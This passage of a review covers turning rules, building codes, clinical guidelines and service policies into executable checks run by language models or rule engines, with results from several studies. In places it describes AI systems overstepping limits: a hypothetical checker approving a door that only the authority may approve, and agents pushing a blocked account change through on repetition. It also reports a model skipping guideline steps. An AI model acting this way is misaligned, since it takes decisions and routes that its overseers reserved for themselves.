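The first three programs all follow the wording, because a law against speeding may not specify how many offenses a long stretch of speeding counts as. Police officers with speed guns rarely need to know, since they usually measure a car once. Only the fourth program departs from the text. The range of results in the experiment therefore reflects both a gap in the law and a choice between wording and purpose.

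There were good reasons to depart from the text. According to Ars Technica, most police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a driver who tried to obey would still have received tickets. But the purpose of a speed limit doesn't determine whether the tolerance should be 5 mph or 10, so a programmer who chooses one is in effect setting a new limit.

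Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads with the programs they had built, the students said no. One would have agreed if she could add a secret exception for herself. The researchers recommended that an official body set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection.

The study covered one commute and used students without legal training, so the spread is weak evidence of what experienced programmers or current models would produce. It does show that programs can give different results even when the rule and the data both use exact numbers.

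In professional baseball, by contrast, *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its automated enforcement. The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional space over home plate, but the automated system for calling balls and strikes checks a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. The league chose and announced that simplification, so players know which zone applies, whereas a driver would have no way to know which of the 52 students had written the program.

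### Thirteen models on wording and purpose

Whether a model can be trusted to look past the wording depends on how it weighs wording against purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied this in five experiments with 13 models. Their stories describe a rule, the reason for it and what someone did. One restaurant, for example, has a notice that forbids dogs, to stop pets from disturbing customers:

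| Who comes in | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

People and models rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the person "broke the rule". The other rules were about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals.

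The first experiment tested 115 people and four models, with each model completing the task 240 times. Some read stories from an earlier study, which the models might have memorized, and the rest read matching stories written after the models' training data ended. Breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on the old stories and 2.78 on the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.08 to 4.2 points on the old stories and 2.62 to 3.54 on the new ones. Defeating the rule's purpose also affected every model's ratings, by 1.7 to 2.56 points on the old stories and 2.43 to 3.19 on the new ones.

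Both people and models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones. Nunes and colleagues had expected the same results from both sets and can't identify the cause. Memorization can't easily explain the change, since the models had never seen the new stories. The difference was small for people, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The other experiments changed the conditions:

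| Experiment | Models | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 | Four system prompts; rating scale in both directions | Wording and purpose mattered in every version |
| 2A | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B (as in the first experiment) | Reminder to answer in 4 seconds or reflect for 15 | Two of four models changed their answers |
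| 2B | As in 1B | The same reminders with varied prompts | All four changed, two of them in the same direction as people |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B | Low, medium or high reasoning effort | Little change in most models |

The reminders in 2A and 2B tested whether models imitate people. People who have to wait before answering rely more on a rule's wording than people who have to hurry. A model that outputs a single number takes the same time either way, so the reminders should change its answer only if it is copying the human pattern. The mixed results suggest that some of the smaller models may have been doing this.

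In experiment 1B, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91. That alone doesn't show that the models take purpose into account, because half the stories are easy ones in which wording and purpose agree. Suppose people's average ratings for Vicky, Louis, Paula and Josh were 7, 5, 3 and 1. A program that ignored purpose and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1 would still have a correlation of 0.89 with those ratings. The separate effects of purpose are better evidence that the models take it into account.

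The hard cases in experiment 2A also show how much models can differ. When only the wording was broken, Claude 3 Opus judged that the person had broken the rule 89% of the time with the reminder to hurry and 98% with the reminder to reflect, compared with 54% and 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When only the purpose was defeated, the corresponding rates were 18% and 24% for Claude and 46% and 49% for Gemini. Claude mostly followed the wording, while Gemini's judgments were split almost evenly in three of the four conditions. A company that replaced one model with the other would change how it enforced its rules, even if the rules themselves stayed the same.

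The models' answers also varied less than people's. The average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, even though the team had adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to match the human spread as closely as possible. The difference was statistically significant for Claude and GPT-4o. Some gap is expected because repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering many times than like a crowd. Steady answers are an advantage in a rule checker, but they can also hide disagreement among people. If half of a group would excuse Louis and half wouldn't, a model that always answers 5 doesn't show the split.

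Reasoning effort changed the answers only modestly. In experiment 3, each model gave 60 sets of answers at each effort level. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model whose overall tendency to find violations changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, breaking a rule's wording raised the share of "yes" answers by about 79 percentage points at low effort and 69 at high effort, so more effort made it somewhat less strict. Nunes and colleagues suggest that models, like people, can usually apply rules without much deliberation. A small follow-up check weakens this conclusion. Sonnet 5 showed its reasoning in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort, so the higher setting may often have produced no extra reasoning.

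### Why lay judgment is a poor guide to a standard

The experiments provide good evidence that a rule's purpose influences models even when nobody asks them to consider it. That influence is welcome in the restaurant door example, but in a building check it could lead a model with clause 7.2 in its prompt to pass an 840 mm door because the door seems safe enough. The report would then show an ordinary pass.

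The stories are also much easier than a technical case. Each one states the purpose of the rule, and the reader can tell at once whether the person's conduct defeats it. Many clauses in standards give no reason, and others serve several purposes that can conflict. A minimum door width, for example, may serve wheelchair users as well as escape. Even when the purpose is clear, it takes engineering evidence, such as data on how smoke spreads, to know whether a narrower door would serve it. Ordinary people have no reliable intuitions about smoke, so a model that matched their judgments perfectly could still be wrong about whether the narrower door is adequate.

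A standard's definition of a technical term takes precedence over popular usage. If most people think of a door's width as the distance between its frames, but clause 7.2 defines it another way, a model that follows the popular meaning has misapplied the clause. Nunes and colleagues similarly distinguish competence with a concept from agreement with people, since a competent model should sometimes answer differently from a person under time pressure.

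### Ordinary meaning depends on how someone asks

When a law or contract doesn't define a word, US judges often look for its ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers of American English would understand by it. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his work on an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning. In a concurring opinion, he argued that models could usefully predict how people use words because they had learned from so much everyday language.

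Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS system inside a car, and the policy covers "car accessories". An earlier study had collected the opinions of 1,338 people on these disputes. The team put each dispute to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models in nine different wordings. Some wordings asked whether the person was covered, and others asked whether the person was *not* covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or changed the order of the options.

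A reader who thinks the GPS is covered should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The models' answers were often inconsistent, and slight changes in format could lead to very different conclusions. Their agreement with people was moderate at best and appeared only for some models and wordings. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in the outcome could exploit this. An insurer, for instance, could try several wordings and show the court only the one that favored it. They also describe an experiment by Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five disputes and found that models were considerably sensitive to the rewording.

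These results seem to conflict with the stability that Nunes and colleagues found when they varied their prompts, but part of the difference is in what each study measured. An average effect over thousands of ratings can stay stable while the answer in a particular dispute changes, and a policyholder cares only about their own dispute. Nunes and colleagues also varied the instructions and the rating scale but didn't negate the question. The models differed too, and newer ones may be steadier. The title of a 2026 paper by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider states that "reasoning" models "are More Robust, but can Diverge from Human Consensus" on a legal interpretation task.

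A checker can use this weakness as a warning sign. For an undefined term such as "dwelling", the program can query both whether the front door of a flat is within a dwelling and whether it is outside one. If the answers contradict each other, the program refers the case to a person. This requires one extra query and catches unstable answers, but not consistent mistakes.

### Equivalent solutions in building codes

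Many building codes handle conflicts between wording and purpose by deciding in advance who may depart from the wording. The 2021 International Building Code gives this role to the building official, who enforces the code locally. It allows an alternative material, design or method if the official finds that it complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to the prescribed solution in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and safety. The official may also modify a requirement when a special reason makes the "strict letter" of the code impractical in an individual case. The change must fit the code's intent and purpose without reducing safety, and the official must record the decision.

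These provisions bring Fuller's argument into the code, because the official has to ask what the requirement is for. They also address much of Schauer's worry, since the applicant has to supply evidence, a named official decides, and others can examine the record.

Performance-based codes, such as New Zealand's building code, set results to achieve, and official "acceptable solutions" describe detailed ways to achieve them. The authority must accept a design that follows one of these solutions. Designers may propose an alternative if the authority is satisfied on reasonable grounds that it meets the code. The alternative can depart from the detailed solution, but it must still achieve the required result. If the code requires everyone to be able to leave within two minutes, a design that takes three fails, however sensible it is otherwise.

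An equivalent-solution provision lets an authority approve a safe design that the wording rejects, but it generally doesn't let a checker reject a design that meets every requirement just because it seems to serve a rule's purpose badly. A faithful model would pass the door with the jamming handle on clause 7.2 and add a note about the handle. Any stricter rule would have to come from the authority that writes the code.

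A faithful translation of clause 7.2 has to include this route if the code provides it. Suppose the invented code also has this clause:

> Clause 1.4, Equivalent solutions (invented). The building authority may approve a departure from a dimension in this code if the applicant shows that the proposed solution serves the purpose of the requirement at least as well. The authority shall record the approval and its conditions.

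A meeting room in a historic town hall has an 820 mm escape door for 40 people, and widening it would mean cutting into a carved stone frame. At 1.3 people per second per meter of width, getting everyone out takes a little over one second longer than it would with a door of the required width. The designer offers an early-warning smoke alarm to compensate. The calculation supports the application, but the official may still doubt the assumed walking speed, or know that the hall holds weekly meetings for people who use walking frames.

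Until the authority decides, the door fails. The end of the door check might look like this:

```
if clear_width(D) >= limit:                     report PASS
else if a recorded approval covers D
        and all its conditions are met today:   report PASS BY APPROVAL
else:                                           report FAIL, see clause 1.4
```

A program without the second test would reject a door that the authority had lawfully approved. A model that reads the whole code for each case could wrongly approve a door because a one-second difference hardly matters to the rule's purpose, although clause 1.4 gives that decision to the authority. A model can still help by finding the relevant clause, running the calculation and drafting the application.

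A program should record the conditions of an approval as carefully as the approval itself. Suppose the authority approves the town hall door for up to 40 people as long as the alarm works. A year later, the council starts holding meetings there for 55 people. The width required under clause 7.2 is still only 850 mm, because 55 is under the 60 in Table 3. But the approval no longer applies, so the door fails. A program that stored only "approved" beside the door would keep passing it.

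## Applying the rules: clinical guidelines in a model or a rule engine

A correct rule can still lead to a wrong decision if the program has the wrong facts, such as an outdated attendance figure for the town hall. Clinical guidelines raise this problem more often than building codes, because a treatment can depend on a dozen facts that different people recorded in different parts of a patient's notes.

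*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer patient who had a 1.8 cm tumor surgically removed. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumor had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which certain drugs target. The doctor prescribed one of these drugs, osimertinib, for at least three years after the surgery. One AI system overlooked the cancerous node and got the stage wrong, though it still recommended osimertinib. Another did not commit to the "after surgery" branch of the guideline and suggested chemotherapy or any drug of the same type as osimertinib. A system could also skip a step, for example by recommending chemotherapy before anyone had tested for the mutation.

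Programs ran clinical rules long before language models existed. Arden Syntax and PROforma, two early languages for executable guidelines, work on structured data, so a finding such as "one positive node" has to be in the right field before a rule can use it. A language model can now fill in that field from the clinical notes. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining work the model should do.

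### MedDEx: a model reads, an engine decides, a model writes

The system that Lu and colleagues built, MedDEx, divides the work into three stages:

1. **Read.** A language model goes through the record and fills in fixed fields, such as earlier treatment and mutations. Most fields accept only values from a set list.
2. **Decide.** A rule engine calculates whatever follows from those facts, such as the stage of the cancer. It then follows the guideline's decision graph, taking one branch at each condition, until it reaches an end point with one or more permitted options.
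3. **Write.** The model writes a treatment plan from the record, the fields and the part of the guideline that belongs to that end point.

The second stage doesn't use a model, so the same fields always lead to the same branch, whereas a model's answers can change even when the model's name stays the same. If the plan is wrong, a doctor can trace the error to a field, the stage, the branch or the final text.

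GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for the rules. The researchers checked it against the guidelines and froze it before testing, but no independent clinician validated it.

The lung cancer rules have nine scenarios, which the engine checks in a fixed order. The last one, for tumors that surgeons can remove, takes every patient who matched none of the others. If the model overlooks a distant metastasis, the engine can therefore direct the patient toward surgery without any warning, even though the cancer has spread. Lu and colleagues tested a version that filled some missing values with defaults, but not one that stops and asks for them.

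MedDEx was tested on two sets of invented cases. Chen, Jiang and colleagues built the larger source, MEGA-CDP, from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines (*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a decision tree and wrote a patient case for each path through it. The test uses 7,458 of these cases, each with a single guideline, so conflicts between guidelines don't arise. The other set, MedGUIDE, has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees.

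| Test and model | One prompt | Best other method | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP conclusions, Qwen3-8B | 83.17% | 83.71% | 96.29% |
| MEGA-CDP conclusions, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.31% | 74.97% | 92.24% |
| MedGUIDE answers, Qwen3-8B | 68.77% | 69.36% | 69.70% |
| MedGUIDE answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.65% | 68.94% | 69.25% |

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat the best alternative by less than half a point. Lu and colleagues explain that several options can remain after the rule engine finishes, so the model still has to choose among them. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx needed 2 model calls per case on this benchmark, while its closest competitor, in which several model "specialists" discuss the patient, needed about 21.

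The large gain on MEGA-CDP should be read cautiously because, as in the Aethis study, the engine's rules and the answer key have the same source, here GPT-5.2's decision trees. The other methods had the same guideline material, so the comparison is good evidence that an engine follows a tree more reliably than a small model does, but not that the tree matches the guideline. Chen and colleagues found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths they checked from 500 guidelines, though a model did part of the checking. The invented cases also contain every fact the path requires, while real notes often leave some out.

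### How misread facts limit the engine

Real notes made the task much harder. *LungCURE* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test containing 1,000 lung cancer cases in Chinese and English. Its first task is to find the TNM stage, which combines the tumor's size and reach (T) with its spread to lymph nodes (N) and to distant parts of the body (M).

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of staging the English cases with Qwen2.5-7B. The model either chose the stage itself or extracted the evidence for a calculator that applied the staging rules.

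| Who works out the stage | T correct | N correct | M correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27.1% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| Calculator, from evidence the model extracted | 52.5% | 70.8% | 67.4% | 26.9% |

The calculator helped a great deal, but the full stage was still wrong in almost three quarters of cases. If errors in the three parts were independent, all three would be right in about 25% of cases (0.525 × 0.708 × 0.674), which is close to the actual figure. Across three small models and both languages, MedDEx got between 18% and 32% of stages exactly right. Misread or missing evidence is a more likely cause of the errors than the calculator, because staging rules are mostly thresholds and lookups, though the calculator may account for some.

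A wrong stage doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. Removing the calculator lowered agreement with the doctors' plans by only 1 to 2 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. For example, once a cancer has spread to distant organs, the size of the original tumor no longer affects which of the nine scenarios applies. Similarly, miscounting 45 people as 30 doesn't change the result under Clause 7.2, but miscounting 61 as 60 does.

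The format in which the model passed on the facts mattered more than which component calculated the stage. Replacing a free-text summary of the patient with fixed fields raised agreement with the doctors' plans by about 9 points. A summary may mention "nodal involvement" without specifying which nodes, but a field for the node group makes it obvious when that detail is missing.

The engine also helps by narrowing what the model reads before it writes. With the correct stage supplied, plan agreement was 65.5. It fell by 4.7 points when the model rather than the engine chose the scenario, and by 15.7 when the model received the guidance for all nine scenarios. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model a short, relevant passage, even when the model selected it.

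### Better prompts and larger models

A well-designed prompt might make the engine unnecessary. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same fields and the correct stage, and asking it to choose the scenario. They compared its choices with scenarios that a keyword program had found in the doctors' plans:

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact scenario | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
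| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model did as well as the engine at choosing the broad group. It still often chose the wrong scenario within the group, such as first-line treatment for a patient whose cancer had progressed after earlier drugs. The engine disagreed with the doctors in a fifth of cases. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the fields or the keyword program, and in others the doctor may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

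All the models in this study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. No published test seems to give the strongest current models the same fields and compare their choices with an engine's. The closest result is from Hao and colleagues, whose system, LCAgent, also selects the scenario by rules. With Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, LCAgent improved staging accuracy by 4.84% and the precision of treatment recommendations by 24.07% over direct prompting. They report gains with GPT-5.2 too. But LCAgent also organizes the evidence and builds a patient profile, so the rules may account for only part of the gain.

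Chen and colleagues tested larger models without an engine, giving each one the full guideline and a case:

| Model | Correct conclusion | Mismatch with the guideline's steps | Correct conclusion when it had to question the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 47.9% | 26.7% |

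GPT-5.4 beat the small Qwen model by only two points on conclusions, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. But these scores can't be compared with MedDEx's 96%. On the same cases, Qwen3-8B scored 60.9% here and 83.2% with a single prompt in the MedDEx study, so the two studies must have presented the material or scored the answers differently.

### Right conclusions by the wrong route

The mismatch column in the table shows how far a model strayed from the guideline's sequence of steps. A second model scores how well each of its steps matches each reference step, from 0 to 1. A program then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing their order, and averages the mismatch over the *K* pairs of steps:

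> mismatch = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − match score)

Suppose the guideline has steps A, B and C, and the model goes straight from A to C. Step B has no matching step, so the mismatch is one step in three, or 33%. GPT-5.4's average of 28.4%, the lowest of 16 models, is nearly as bad. Many partly matching steps could also produce that average.

A model can make the right decision without following the steps correctly. In one conversation with a simulated patient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided correctly even though it omitted a step, skipped ahead, reversed two steps and added an unnecessary one. Chen and colleagues consider such decisions unsafe and hard to review. A doctor who never asks about allergies may prescribe a suitable drug to most patients but harm one who is allergic to it.

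Some of these deviations are harmless. Asking about kidney function before age usually makes no difference, and GPT-5.2 may have set the order in the tree. Human reviewers agreed with the measure 90% of the time about which of two routes was closer to the reference. This supports using it to measure similarity, but the reviewers didn't judge whether the differences would hurt anyone.

### CPGPrompt: asking the model at every branch

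MedDEx has the model read the record before the engine starts. In *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a program keeps the decision tree and prompts the model with questions about the patient at each branch. A model first drafts the tree from the guideline, and the researchers check it by hand. The program then sends GPT-4o yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a "thunderclap headache", which peaks within seconds. A diagnosis of migraine requires at least two of three features, so the program sends a question about each feature and counts the yes answers. It also logs every answer.

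Deng and colleagues tested the system on 323 invented cases of headache, low back pain and possible prostate cancer. It referred every patient who needed a referral, but a program that referred everyone would have done almost as well, because all 99 back pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases counted as referrals. For headaches, the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral.

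Choosing the right action was harder than deciding whether to refer. The F1 score was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headaches. The prostate guideline relies mainly on blood test thresholds, which are easy to check. The model had more trouble with time limits in the back pain guideline, such as pain "not improving after 1–6 weeks". In the headache cases, it often counted a symptom as a reason to refer even though the patient had denied having it.

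The tree puts the most urgent conditions first, so a single wrong "yes" can end the process early. If a patient with a harmless headache needs 20 correct "no" answers to reach the end, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" each time, the chance of reaching the end is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Deng and colleagues found that the system usually did stop before the end of the guideline's path. Stopping early is safer than missing an emergency, but it would send many people with ordinary headaches to emergency departments. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes at each branch.

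### MedGuideX: training a model on executable guidelines

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses executable rules only to produce training data, so no rule engine runs when the model answers. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 US guideline documents and turned them into decision trees, and an ordinary program converted the trees into Python functions.

| Stage | Remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
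|---|---|---|
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 | |
| Usable recommendations | 3,796 | 827 without a clear condition and action; 127 near-duplicates |
| Valid decision trees | 2,800 | 996 that failed a model's check for completeness, clarity and support in the source |
| Working functions | 2,793 | 7 |

About 59% of the candidates survived. Nearly all the losses came before the final conversion, which failed only seven times because turning a tidy tree into code is mechanical. Before this count began, the pipeline took at most four passages from each document and two recommendations from each passage, so a guideline with 50 recommendations could contribute no more than eight.

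A function could pass the automated checks and still be wrong, because they compared it only with its tree. In a separate check against the source guideline, Shen and colleagues found an error in a rule about collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean-catch sample isn't possible, but the function could recommend both methods because it didn't give the exception priority. Correcting the function changed the reference answers in four of that rule's six "what if" exercises. Shen and colleagues didn't estimate how many other functions have similar errors.

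The training questions came from running the functions on invented patients, with each function's output as the correct answer. For a "what if" exercise, the program changes one fact about the patient, runs the function again and keeps the exercise only if the recommendation changes. The exercise also hides another fact, which the model has to infer from the original recommendation.

Sometimes a model can't infer the hidden fact. One rule applies when the number of patients in an intensive care unit reaches three times its usual capacity. With 30 patients, the rule doesn't apply whether the capacity is 12 or 13. With 36, it applies only if the capacity is 12. A model given only the result for 30 patients therefore can't infer the result for 36.

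Training improved the model's decisions on guidelines that weren't in its training data. The test had 100 original cases, each with two variants that changed a single fact. That change altered the recommendation in only one of the two variants. Each model's prompt included the relevant guideline passage.

| Model | Original case | Recommendation stays the same | Recommendation changes | All 300 |
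|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 66% | 61% | 49% | 58.7% |
| Trained on answers a model wrote from the guideline | 72% | 67% | 54% | 64.3% |
| MedGuideX, trained on answers from the functions | 74% | 70% | 61% | 68.3% |

More than half of the improvement came simply from training on guideline questions. The functions added another four percentage points, or 12 cases out of 300, which could partly be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the answers, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with clinicians. Even after training and with the guideline provided, MedGuideX got almost a third of the decisions wrong. Two model judges found a correct decision with sound reasoning in only 59% and 60% of its responses.

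The format of the training material also affected the results. On four tests of medical reasoning, MedGuideX raised a model's average score from 53.3% to 58.9%, while training the same model on the raw text of the guidelines lowered it to 48.5%.

Each MedGuideX function covers a single recommendation, but a patient's path through a guideline may start with a test on one page and continue with a treatment on another. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) converts whole guidelines instead. It splits the document into parts, marks where the decision process enters and leaves each part, and joins the parts into one graph, merging duplicate steps and keeping links to the source. For the urine rule, such a graph could keep the exception connected to the step it limits, if the model extracts both correctly.

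### PolicyGuide: keeping track of a procedure

A procedure that runs over a whole conversation adds another difficulty, because someone has to remember which steps are complete. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, studied this in customer service, where an AI agent can change a customer's account. One telecom policy sets out how to handle an overdue bill:

1. Check that the bill is overdue and how much the customer owes.
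2. Send a payment request and tell the customer to look for it.
3. Take the payment only after the customer accepts.
4. Confirm that the bill now counts as paid.

If the company has suspended the phone line, the agent may restore it only after the customer has paid every overdue bill, and must then ask the customer to restart the phone. A check on the final action can't fix an earlier missed step, and it may never run if the remaining steps happen on the customer's phone.

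PolicyGuide converts the written policy into a workflow graph before any conversation starts. GPT-5.4 wrote the graphs, and Kang and colleagues checked them against the policies without editing them. Each time the customer sends a message, a second model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first incomplete step, and sends the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph, so neither model has to track it. The verifier still judges whether each step is complete, so PolicyGuide is less predictable than MedDEx's engine.

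In the main test, the customers were simulated and GPT-5.4 was both agent and verifier. The scores below are the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same team, checks only proposed changes to an account.

| Policy | Requirements that depend on earlier steps | Agent alone | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
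| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide helped most where the order of steps mattered most. Its gain on retail tasks and its lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks were both too small to distinguish from chance.

Giving the agent the workflow graph without a verifier was much less effective. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent alone completed 25.0% of the tasks in all four attempts. It completed 32.5% with the graph in its prompt, 35.0% with a verifier that had only the policy text, and 67.5% with the full system. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered its score from 57.5% to 35.0%.

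Many conversations that reached the right result still broke the procedure. Two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of steps in the telecom tasks and applied them to 160 conversations per system. PolicyGuide reached the right result in 142 but followed every applicable rule in only 90. The agent alone reached the right result in 79 and followed every rule in 28. In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failures, the verifier had instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human too early, although the policy included a repair.

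PolicyGuide's extra supervision cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task and made conversations take more than five times as long. It blocks only the first unauthorized change to an account after each customer message, then lets the agent try again so that it can correct itself. In a test that forced an agent to repeat the blocked change immediately, the change went through in all 13 trials.

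## Measuring whether a translation is faithful

A system can reach the right result without following every rule, as PolicyGuide often did in its telecom tests. Any measurement of a translated standard therefore depends on what the researchers compare. There are four main methods:

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | The form of two translations | A trusted translation | A wrong number or condition in a rule of the right shape |
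| Outcomes on test cases | The results of a translation and the expected results | Cases with known answers | Any mistake that no test case triggers |
| Translation back into prose | A description of the formal rule and the original text, or two formal versions | No reference | Details that the description leaves out |
| Expert review | The rule and the reviewer's understanding of the standard | Qualified people with enough time | Misreadings the reviewers share, and errors in code they can't read |

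### Similarity to a reference

The simplest measures compare two translations as text. One of them, BLEU, counts the short runs of words they share. *SemantEq* (2026), on checking formal mathematics, cites earlier findings that BLEU penalizes valid rewording and doesn't track experts' judgments of accuracy. For clause 7.2, `width >= 850` means the same as `not (width < 850)` but looks more like `width >= 580`, which wrongly accepts a 700 mm door.

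A program can also try to prove that two translations are equivalent, though a failed attempt doesn't show that they differ. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of university-level mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its program proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70, although every translation in those pairs had already passed an automatic test of faithfulness.

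### Structure and outcomes in a Dutch permit portal

The Netherlands has an online portal where people can find out whether an activity, such as putting up a wind turbine, needs a permit. Its rules are decision models, which are linked tables that turn a person's answers into a result. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used 95 of these models as references. Fifty determine what the law requires for an activity, such as a permit or a notification, and 45 check whether a submission is complete.

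GPT-5.1 wrote its own version of each model, with one worked example in the prompt and one of four kinds of input:

- the legal text alone;
- the text with labels for who does what to whom;
- the text with a list of the expected inputs and outputs;
- the text with both the labels and the list.

It made five attempts at each model with each kind of input, or 1,900 in total.

Graus measured structural similarity by treating each model as a diagram of connected boxes and comparing the shortest paths between boxes. The measure accounts for whether a box is an input, a decision or an output, but not for the contents of the tables inside, so raising a limit from 2 m to 20 m would not change the score.

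| Input | Similarity, models of legal outcomes | Similarity, models of submission requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.315 | 0.356 |
| Text and labels | 0.320 | 0.430 |
| Text and list | 0.433 | 0.549 |
| Text, labels and list | 0.432 | 0.551 |

Naming the expected inputs and outputs raised similarity by 37% for outcome models and 54% for requirements models. Some of this gain is built into the comparison, because the list came from the reference model. GPT-5.1 therefore started with the right input boxes, which count toward the score. In a new project, a legal expert would have to write the list, though Graus argues that experts would do this analysis anyway.

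Graus ran the reference and generated models on the same inputs and compared the results. This was practical for 58 of the 95 models, which together had 13,080 possible input combinations. He tested only versions written with the list, because the others had no common set of inputs. On average, the generated models matched the reference on 51.3% of cases without the labels and 53.1% with them.

These are poor scores. Requirements models matched in about 60% of cases, but they have only two possible results, so a program that always gave the more common one would score at least 50%. Outcome models matched in 40–43% of cases, but 17 of the 24 contain a placeholder input that is always false in the portal. Excluding those 17 raised agreement from 42.6% to 57.3%, though it left only seven models.

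The best of five attempts was often much better. With the labels and the list, the best attempt matched the reference on every case for 19 of the 58 models, and on at least 90% of cases for 29. But picking it out required the reference, which someone translating a new law wouldn't have.

High structural similarity did not guarantee the same outcomes. Among generated models with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36% gave the right result in fewer than half the cases. For example, the model that checks submissions about wind turbine noise had a similarity of 0.85 but matched in only 30% of cases. Its boxes were connected in much the same way, but its tables contained different rules.

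The model for alarm system permits had a similarity of only 0.37 to the reference model but gave the same result on every case. GPT-5.1 had replaced nine decision boxes with two. About half the boxes in the reference models pass a value along unchanged, so removing them lowers similarity without affecting the result.

A generated model can match the reference on every tested outcome and still differ from it. In the alarm system reference, two of the yes-or-no inputs matter only because the applicant has to answer them. The generated model ignored both. Graus considers this a valid simplification because yes and no give the same result. But if the tests didn't include blank answers, as his explanation suggests, the generated model could accept an incomplete application that the reference would reject.

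GPT-5.1 is no longer a strong model, and Graus ran it with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so current models may well match more often. A better model wouldn't make the structural measure more informative, though, because the measure would still leave out the contents of the tables.

### One duty in sixteen cases

Another of the portal's wind turbine models determines whether someone must notify the authorities before construction. It asks four yes-or-no questions, and the duty applies if

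> the turbine generates electricity, **and** its rotor is more than 2 m across, **and** it is not part of a wind farm with three or more turbines, **and** it is not in the North Sea.

Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations of answers, and the duty applies in only one. A translation that never applies the duty is right in 15 of 16 cases, or 93.75%. A translation that leaves out the North Sea condition gets the same score, because its only mistake is to apply the duty to a turbine at sea that meets the other three conditions.

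Recall and precision distinguish missed duties from wrongly applied ones. Recall measures how often the translation applies a duty when one exists. Precision measures how often a duty exists when the translation applies one.

| Translation | Cases where it applies the duty | Agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never applies the duty | 0 | 93.75% | 0% | Undefined |
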